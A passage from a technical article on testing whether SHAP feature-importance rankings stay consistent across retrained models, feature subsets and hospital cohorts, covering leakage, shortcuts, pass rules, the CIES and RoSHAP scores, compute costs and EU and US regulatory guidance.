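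Even where the guarantee applies, it protects only against selecting features with no real link to the outcome. Stability selection would correctly keep a billing code for palliative care because the code is linked to death, but the hospital model would still be useless as an early warning.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumption of exchangeability by changing what the method guarantees. They call a feature's selection probability low if the method would select it in no more than a share $\theta$ of random halves. For these features,

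$$\text{expected number kept} \le \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1} \times \text{expected number selected in one run}$$

If the method selects 50 of 1,000 features and $\theta$ is set at the average rate of 0.05, a threshold of $\pi$ = 0.6 lets through at most a quarter as many low-probability features as a single run would. Shah and Samworth argue that a precise definition of signal and noise isn't helpful here. Their guarantee covers which features the method selects reproducibly, and a consistency check measures the same thing.

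Later versions are closer to SHAP. Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024), in *Nonparametric IPSS*, obtain tighter limits with importance scores from boosted trees and random forests. They select every feature whose score exceeds a threshold, repeat this over a range of thresholds, and suggest SHAP values as an extension. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) lists SHAP among the scores suitable for a related method, which looks for features that change how well a treatment works. Developers with hundreds of features may find such methods more informative than a top-five comparison, but these methods also miss leakage.

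### Flaws that survive agreement

A leaked column is often the best predictor in the table, so different kinds of model tend to agree on it. In the hospital study by Ramadan and colleagues, two common precautions did not expose the leak. The researchers removed codes that were closely related to others, and they tested on later admissions from patients who were not in the training set, but those later records had the same leak.

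Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, show how a leak can survive the removal of the most obvious column. They combined two public autism screening datasets, for a total of 7,129 records. Each record contains ten questionnaire answers, their total score, a few personal details and a label for autistic traits. The label is based on the score. Among toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the score is above 3. For older participants, the link is looser but still strong.

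| Features in the model | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| All, including the score | 1.000 |
| Without the score | 0.946 |
| Without the score and the ten answers | 0.766 |
| Also without age group | 0.694 |
| Also without age | 0.536 |

The answers determine the score, so a model still has most of the information behind the label after the score is removed. Reaching 0.946 without the score therefore doesn't show that the model is free of leakage.

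**Shortcuts.** The last two rows of the table show how two methods can agree on a misleading ranking. In the model without the questionnaire, SHAP and permutation importance both ranked the two age features highest. But age largely identifies which dataset a record came from, and 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with about 30% in the other dataset. When Ben Ammar and Karamti trained models on each dataset separately, the best AUC was 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the others, both lower than the 0.766 for the combined data. Part of the apparent effect of age was therefore a difference between datasets. Some of it may be a real association with autism, but the SHAP ranking cannot separate the two.

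Watson and colleagues describe a similar case from medical imaging, in which models for detecting pneumonia relied on markers such as a metal token that radiologists had placed in the X-ray. The tokens indicated which hospital had taken the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. This was enough for an AUC of 0.773, but the model did not generalise to other hospitals. Retraining it on data from the same hospitals could easily produce the same shortcut.

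**Biased labels.** If the outcome column is systematically wrong, every model learns the same error. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that outcomes based on billing codes are often unreliable, because hospitals record some conditions too rarely and others too often. A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) predicts which heart patients will have an invasive examination of their arteries within 90 days of a scan. SHAP and the model's built-in importance scores agreed on the top three features and had the same five features in their top five. But the label records what doctors decided, not whether the patient needed the examination. Chunta and colleagues cite a national registry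 in which only about 38% of patients who had the examination electively had obstructive disease. They acknowledge that their model could reproduce existing over- or under-referral.

**A proxy in every subset.** Comparing feature subsets can't expose a flaw that all the subsets share. The autism data without the score have 15 features, ten of which are questionnaire answers, so any subset of six or more features includes at least one answer. A developer could train a thousand models on random subsets of eight features, and all of them would contain the leak.

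### Which subsets could expose each flaw

The subset has to remove everything that carries the suspected information, which requires knowing how the data came about:

| Possible flaw | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Fitted to noise | The same features, retrained on separate random samples |
| Leakage | All features against only those known at the time of prediction |
| Shortcut through the data source | With and without features that identify the source, and separate models for each source |
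| Biased label | No feature subset; train on a better measure of the outcome |
| Proxy in every subset | With and without the whole group of features that carry the same information |

To guard against leakage, Ramadan and colleagues recommend first fixing the time of prediction, then checking whether each feature would be known by that time. They advise developers to use the time when the record system stored a value, since other timestamps can be misleading. Developers can then choose a feature subset based on availability, without guessing which features are suspicious.

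Developers can check for a surviving proxy by training a model to predict the removed column from the remaining ones. If the model predicts it well, the remaining columns still contain the information. In the autism data, this test would show that the questionnaire answers reveal the score. A poor prediction is less conclusive, because the remaining columns may still contain the part of the information that matters for the outcome.

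In these comparisons, accuracy is often more revealing than the ranking. In the autism study, removing the score and answers lowered the best AUC from 1.000 to 0.766, and it would have done so even if the remaining features had kept their order. A large fall doesn't prove leakage, because removing a legitimate predictor also lowers accuracy, so somebody still has to find out when and how the removed column was recorded.

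### When disagreement is harmless or useful

The earlier figure of 90% agreement for sound models is too high for many datasets. If several features are strongly correlated, sound models may often rely on different ones. Suppose sound models agree only 40% of the time and models fitted to noise agree 20% of the time. Disagreement then lowers confidence that a model is sound from 80% to 75%, rather than to the 33% implied by the earlier figure. Developers should therefore check whether disagreement comes from interchangeable features or near-ties before treating it as a warning.

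SHAP explanations can also disagree because they correctly describe models that work differently, as the deletion test in the freight study suggested. If SHAP had produced the same ranking for all six models, the explanations would have been less accurate, even though they would have looked more consistent.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, generalize this into a principle they call model relativism. When two models make similar predictions, their explanations should differ if the models use different mechanisms and match if they use the same ones. They object to judging explanations against one ideal answer for the whole Rashomon set, because this rewards methods that hide differences between models.

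Agreement has a weakness as a target, because a method that ignored the model and ranked features by their correlation with the outcome would pass any consistency check without explaining anything. It would give every model the same ranking on the same data. Developers can guard against this by including a model that they know works differently, such as one that has to rely on debt because they removed income and its close substitutes. If the ranking of the remaining features should change for that model but barely does, agreement among the other models is little evidence that they are sound.

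Rawal and colleagues propose a different test of explanations, called AXE. For each case, it tries to recover the model's prediction from cases with similar values of the features that the explanation ranks highest. A good explanation should pick out the features that best recover the prediction. The test does not require different models to agree. But if two features are nearly identical, either will recover the predictions about equally well, so AXE cannot show which one the model uses.

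Once developers know that equally accurate models work differently, they can choose between them. If one loan model relies on missed payments and another on the applicant's phone type, the first is probably the safer choice, because the link between phone type and default could easily change. Houkes and colleagues note that learning that a result is not robust can be valuable in itself. Developers can manipulate explanations, so agreement is weaker evidence when the person reporting it has an interest in passing the check.

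### Agreement across separate cohorts

Comparing patient groups from different hospitals can rule out explanations for agreement that retraining at one hospital cannot. For example, a metal token used at one hospital should not help a model trained at another that doesn't use it. Suppose sound models agree across hospitals 80% of the time, and models that rely on a local shortcut agree 30% of the time. If developers were already 80% confident that their model was sound, agreement would raise their confidence to 91%. This applies only if they train a separate model at each hospital, and published comparisons often apply one model to both.

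In *Dense phenotyping from electronic health records enables machine learning-based prediction* (2022), Abraham, Le and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict preterm birth from diagnosis codes recorded before 28 weeks of pregnancy, using data from 16,857 women at Vanderbilt University's hospitals. They then computed aggregate SHAP values separately for 4,215 other women at Vanderbilt and 5,978 at the University of California, San Francisco. The two sets of values had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and shared ten of their top 15 features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.5).

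The correlation between SHAP values at the two hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets come from the Vanderbilt model. Codes the model never uses have a SHAP value of zero at both hospitals, which raises the correlation if they are included. The codes it does use have the same role in the model at both. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the model responds to the same codes in both groups of women, and a model trained in San Francisco might have learned something quite different.

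For the same reason, the five differences in the top 15 are not necessarily a bad sign. A feature's aggregate SHAP value depends on how common it is as well as on how the model uses it. If a linear model adds $b$ to the risk of everyone with a certain diagnosis, and a share $m$ of patients have it, the aggregate SHAP value with a background sample from the same population is

$$2\,b\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose a diagnosis adds 0.3 to a model's predicted risk. Its aggregate SHAP value is 0.054 at a hospital where 10% of patients have it, but only 0.029 at one where 5% do. A second diagnosis, which adds 0.1 and affects half of all patients at both hospitals, has a value of 0.05 at each. The two diagnoses therefore swap ranks between hospitals even though the model is the same.

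The model's accuracy is better evidence that it transfers. Its AUC was 0.72 at Vanderbilt and 0.80 in San Francisco, although the San Francisco women were about nine years older on average and had a lower rate of preterm birth (6% compared with 13%). But some of the top features were codes for screening visits and for supervising high-risk pregnancies. These codes may partly reflect what doctors already suspected, and doctors at both hospitals could use them in the same way.

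Chunta and colleagues also trained one model on 8,823 patients in Calgary and tested it on 10,596 in Edmonton. Age, use of nitrates for chest pain and low HDL cholesterol were the strongest predictors in both cohorts. The AUC of the 15-feature version was also similar, at 0.698 in Calgary and 0.687 in Edmonton. But both cities are in Alberta, and much of the data came from the same provincial databases, so a recording error there could affect both cohorts in the same way.

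A third cohort, in Ottawa, illustrates how a stable feature ranking can miss poor calibration. Only 3.0% of patients there had the invasive examination, compared with 13.2% in Calgary and 12.0% in Edmonton. Chunta and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences in referral practice and access to the procedure, and say the model would need recalibration before use at a new site. If a model's average prediction in Ottawa stayed near Calgary's rate, it would be more than four times Ottawa's actual rate. The feature ranking could still be identical, because SHAP values describe differences from the average prediction and do not show whether that average is right.

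A better test of whether the same features matter in both places is to train one model in each cohort with the same settings and features. Developers can then explain both models on the patients from the first cohort, using one shared background sample, and repeat this with the patients and background from the second. If the two models' explanations differ for the same patients, the models have learned different things. If each model's feature ranking changes between cohorts but the two rankings match within each cohort, the patients differ and the models are probably similar. Even matching explanations in every comparison would not rule out leakage that both hospitals share, such as billing codes that staff finalise after discharge.

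## Turning the check into a deployment decision

Agreement between SHAP explanations means different things for different flaws, so no single score is enough to decide whether to deploy a model. The check can still be useful if developers decide in advance what they are testing and what they will do about each result.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim, such as "if we retrain this model next quarter, it will still rely mainly on repayment history and income".
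2. Group correlated features and keep the same groups throughout.
3. Choose the feature subsets, and write down which groups should rise, fall or stay in place in each one.
4. Fix the accuracy floor, the agreement score and the pass rule.
5. Train several models on each subset, with a new seed and a new sample of the training rows each time.
6. Compute SHAP values with the same cases, background sample and settings for every model.
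7. Score the agreement on shared groups. Compare it with the agreement between retrained copies of the full model, and with models trained on shuffled labels.
8. Investigate every large change that nobody predicted, even if the overall score is good.

In step 7, the similarity between retrained copies of the full model is a realistic target for the reduced models, because even those copies rarely agree perfectly. The reduced models should at least beat the shuffled-label score.

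### A worked case

Take an invented lender that has trained boosted trees on 20 columns to predict default. Its developers want to show that the model relies mainly on repayment history and the applicant's finances, and would still do so after retraining. Grouping columns with a correlation above 0.7 leaves 12 groups. The developers train ten models on all the features and ten on each of three subsets, then compare the top five groups. They set these rules:

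- The AUC of each reduced model must be within 0.03 of the full model's.
- Its average Jaccard similarity with the full models may be at most 0.10 lower than the full models' similarity with each other.
- No group may move more than two places unless the developers predicted it.

Two top-five lists that differ by one group score 0.67, so the margin of 0.10 allows such a difference in about three more of every ten comparisons.

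| Removed from the model | Predicted effect | AUC | Similarity, first round | Similarity, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Income column | Salary band replaces it, so the group keeps its place | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Savings group | Other groups keep their order | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Loan-purpose group | Other groups keep their order | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

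In the first round, the reduced models need a similarity of at least 0.74 to pass. The first two subsets pass. The third scores 0.58 and fails, although its score is well above 0.41, the highest from 19 rounds of shuffled labels. Without loan purpose, the weekday of the application rises from ninth place to fourth.

The developers repeat the SHAP calculation with a new background sample, and the jump remains, so they look at the loans themselves. One broker submitted its car-loan applications in batches on Mondays, and its customers defaulted unusually often. The full model could identify many of these loans by their purpose, but without that column the weekday became the best indicator. The lender has since stopped working with the broker, so Monday applications will no longer indicate a higher risk of default.

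The developers remove the broker's loans from the training and test data, because if they deleted only the weekday column, the model would still overestimate the risk of other car loans. They then repeat the whole check. The full model's AUC falls to 0.79, but all three subsets now pass. The lender deploys this version despite its lower AUC, once it has also passed its other tests.

A second round also gives a model another chance to pass by luck. Developers can limit this by setting a maximum number of rounds beforehand and reserving some cases for the last round.

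### Pass rules in use

Published pass rules vary a lot, and their authors rarely explain the numbers. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, used records of 206 children at three Italian hospitals to predict which of them would need oxygen. The best of their nine models was a support vector machine with an AUC of 0.97. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the same size, in which some cases appear more than once) from 165 training cases and computed SHAP values on each. They called a feature stable if it met three conditions:

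- It was in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples.
- The standard deviation of its aggregate SHAP value was below 30% of the mean.
- It pushed predictions in the same direction in at least 85% of the samples.

They give no reason for these figures. The first condition is easier to meet when there are fewer features, since a random ranking of 12 features would put each one in the top ten 83% of the time. A feature could also move between first and tenth place and still meet the condition. This made no difference here, because the five leading features were in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples.

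A bigger problem is that their description of the procedure doesn't mention retraining the model. If they kept it fixed, the result shows only that the ranking doesn't depend much on which children they explained. Retraining could change the ranking much more, because only about 34 of the 165 children would have needed oxygen.

One of the five stable features was respiratory distress, which is also a reason to give oxygen under the guidelines the hospitals generally followed. Two others were the percentage of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes. These overlap so much that they should probably count as one group.

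In the second example, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained 14 models on 233 patients with 15 features, and recomputed the best network's SHAP values on 200 bootstrap samples. They report that the top five features ranked there in 70% of the samples, and call this moderate stability. It is unclear whether each feature was in the top five in 70% of samples or all five were there together that often. The latter would mean much more stability, because if features moved independently, each would have to be in the top five in about 93% of samples for all five to be there together in 70%.

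They also required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60 between the top five features of their three best models, a threshold they chose in advance and call pragmatic. Two top-five sets have a similarity of 0.43 if they share three features and 0.67 if they share four, so any cut-off between those values requires at least four shared features. The result was 0.67, although one of the three rankings used built-in importance scores instead of SHAP.

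Two top-five lists drawn at random from 15 features would share at least four features only 1.7% of the time, so this agreement is well above chance. But the shared features included both weight and body mass index before surgery, which carry nearly the same information.

The study also shows that a stricter cut-off doesn't reveal when features are too close to the outcome. Remission meant low HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, without diabetes drugs. The network's top five features included the use of these drugs, which is part of that definition, and weight regain and body mass index after surgery, which the researchers measured at the same time as remission. When they removed nine features this close to the outcome, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760 (on a test set of only 23 patients). Algeffari and colleagues found the problem by removing the features, and raising the cut-off from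 70% to 99% wouldn't have exposed it. They say the full model describes current remission rather than predicting it.

The best justification for a cut-off would be evidence that models scoring above it work better after deployment, but neither study has this evidence. Without it, developers can at least set the cut-off above chance, allow for normal retraining noise, and make it stricter when a mistake would do more harm.

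They also need enough runs to support the percentage they choose. If a feature is in the top five in all of ten independent runs, its true rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). To show a rate of at least 90%, it has to be there in $n$ runs out of $n$, where

$$0.9^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

This takes 29 runs without a single failure. For a rate of 80%, 14 are enough.

### CIES and RoSHAP

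Two recent scores combine several aspects of stability into one number, but neither measures quite what a consistency check does. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability, or CIES. It measures how much the explanation of one case changes when its inputs change slightly. They add random noise of about 3% to each numerical feature, repeat this 20 times, and recompute the SHAP values without retraining the model:

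$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j - \phi'_j|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j|}\right)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the original SHAP value of feature $j$, and $\phi'_j$ is its value after the noise. The weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's rank, so changes to the top-ranked features count most. For the loan applicant with SHAP values of 0.25 for debt and 0.15 for income, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If noise typically changes both values by 0.03, the score is 1 − 0.03/0.217, or 0.86.

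Models whose output changes smoothly get better CIES scores, whatever features they use. Văduva and colleagues found that the correlation between CIES and prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests and 0.33 to 0.44 for three kinds of boosted trees.

A poor model can also have a high CIES. On data about employees leaving a company, a random forest had a CIES of 0.936 but an F1 score of only 0.172. Adding synthetic examples of leavers to the training data raised F1 to 0.333 and lowered CIES to 0.772. Choosing between these two forests on CIES would favor the one that was worse at finding leavers.

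The researchers describe scores above 0.8 as highly credible but don't derive that figure. They also argue that CIES is better than an unweighted version because the two scores differed significantly in all 24 comparisons. This shows that the weighting changes the score, but not that it makes the score more accurate. CIES is most useful as a separate test for explanations that a business will show to individual customers, whose recorded income may be off by a few percent.

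RoSHAP is closer to a consistency check because it involves retraining. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, train a new model on each bootstrap sample, compute SHAP values for the cases left out of it, and add up each feature's absolute values. The score for feature $j$ is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all runs. A feature scores well if models use it often, give it a lot of credit and give it a similar amount each time. If two features are never at zero, one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24.

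In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten features that mattered in its top 12. A single SHAP run ranked five of them in its top 12 and gave the strongest feature a value of zero.

RoSHAP's formula penalises features that have good substitutes. Suppose a model relies mostly on income in half the runs and mostly on salary band in the other half, so that each feature gets a total of 10 in half the runs and 2 in the rest. Each has a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, and scores 9. Loan size, with a steady total of about 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 50, even though income and salary band together always get 12, more than twice as much as loan size. Developers should therefore group correlated features before using RoSHAP.

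RoSHAP ranks features but has no built-in threshold for passing a model. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the training method itself to future work.

### What each result should lead to

A model that passes the consistency check still needs other tests, such as checking whether each top feature will be available at prediction time. Developers should also save the feature ranking, because a large change in it after retraining would be worth investigating.

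A fail should lead to an investigation before anyone rejects the model. It makes sense to start with the cheapest explanation, which is usually noise in the SHAP calculation. What to do next depends on the cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Response |
|---|---|
| Noise in the SHAP calculation | Use a larger background sample and compare again |
| Interchangeable features | Accept the model, but report the features as a group |
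| Models fitted to noise | Collect more data, simplify the model or average several models |
| A feature whose meaning will change | Remove its influence, retrain and repeat the check |
| Nobody can find the cause | Delay deployment, or limit the model to uses where mistakes are easy to correct |

An unclear result usually means that there were too few runs. If the required similarity is 0.74 and the confidence interval is 0.70 to 0.80, more runs may resolve it. Developers should set a maximum number of runs beforehand. If the result is still unclear at that point, they can drop the claim that depends on it, for example by reporting debt and savings as tied for fourth place. If the deployment decision depends on that claim, they should treat the result as a fail.

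Consistency is safer as a minimum requirement than as the way to choose between models. Models that meet the requirement can be compared on other grounds, such as accuracy, calibration and whether their main features will stay reliable. The most consistent model may be consistent only because its training involves little randomness, it uses very few features or its data includes a leaked column. Choosing models by consistency also gives teams a reason to pick feature subsets that barely affect the feature ranking.

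### What the check costs

The number of training runs is the number of feature subsets times the number of model classes times the number of repeats of each combination. The lender's first round needed 4 × 1 × 10 = 40. The developers ran the shuffled-label baseline only for the full feature set, but it still added 190 runs because each of the 19 shuffles required ten new models. This brought the total to 230. The second round doubled the total to 460 because the training data had changed.

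On a single machine, 230 runs take about four hours if each run takes a minute, and about 29 days if each takes three hours. Computing the SHAP values takes additional time. A developer with a slow model can start with the full feature set and the one subset most likely to reveal a problem, and run the baseline only if the agreement is not obviously above chance.

Fewer repeats may be enough for the strongest features. In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues, ten runs put as many of the real features in the top 12 as 1,000 runs did. But the weaker real features ranked lower with ten runs, and the lowest-ranked one fell from 85th place to 317th.

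Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models to find unstable pairs of features, and at least 25 to average SHAP values. They also offer a quick screen that needs only one tree-based model. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable. That figure does not show how many unstable pairs the screen missed, so finding none is not a reason to skip training the additional models.

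### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the EU and the US expect developers to explain and test important models, but the main texts do not require them to compare SHAP rankings. In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

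This obligation does not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to these dates.

Explanation methods can help providers comply with Article 13. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, connects these methods to several parts of the article, including the information that helps users understand the output. An unstable explanation would do this badly, which is a good reason to run a consistency check, but the law does not specify a method.

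Caraker and colleagues go further, arguing that unstable SHAP rankings are a "known and foreseeable" circumstance that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). This is their own interpretation, and it is debatable whether that point of the Act covers explanations, since it is about circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The current guidance for US banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other federal bank regulators. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which many older articles on model validation still cite. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI, but not generative or agentic AI.

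The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks should generally validate a model before its first use, and test more important models more rigorously. Validation includes assessing the model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes and monitoring it in use.

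A consistency check fits best under the assessment of a model's design. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve's guidance mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical alternatives. The check combines the two, so a bank could reasonably include it as evidence. The Federal Reserve also warns that models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail together, which is a reason not to read too much into their agreement.

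In 2024, regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. These encourage manufacturers to tell users how a device performs and, where possible, how it reaches its results. They are not binding and do not include a consistency check. Device approval depends on other rules, which differ between countries.
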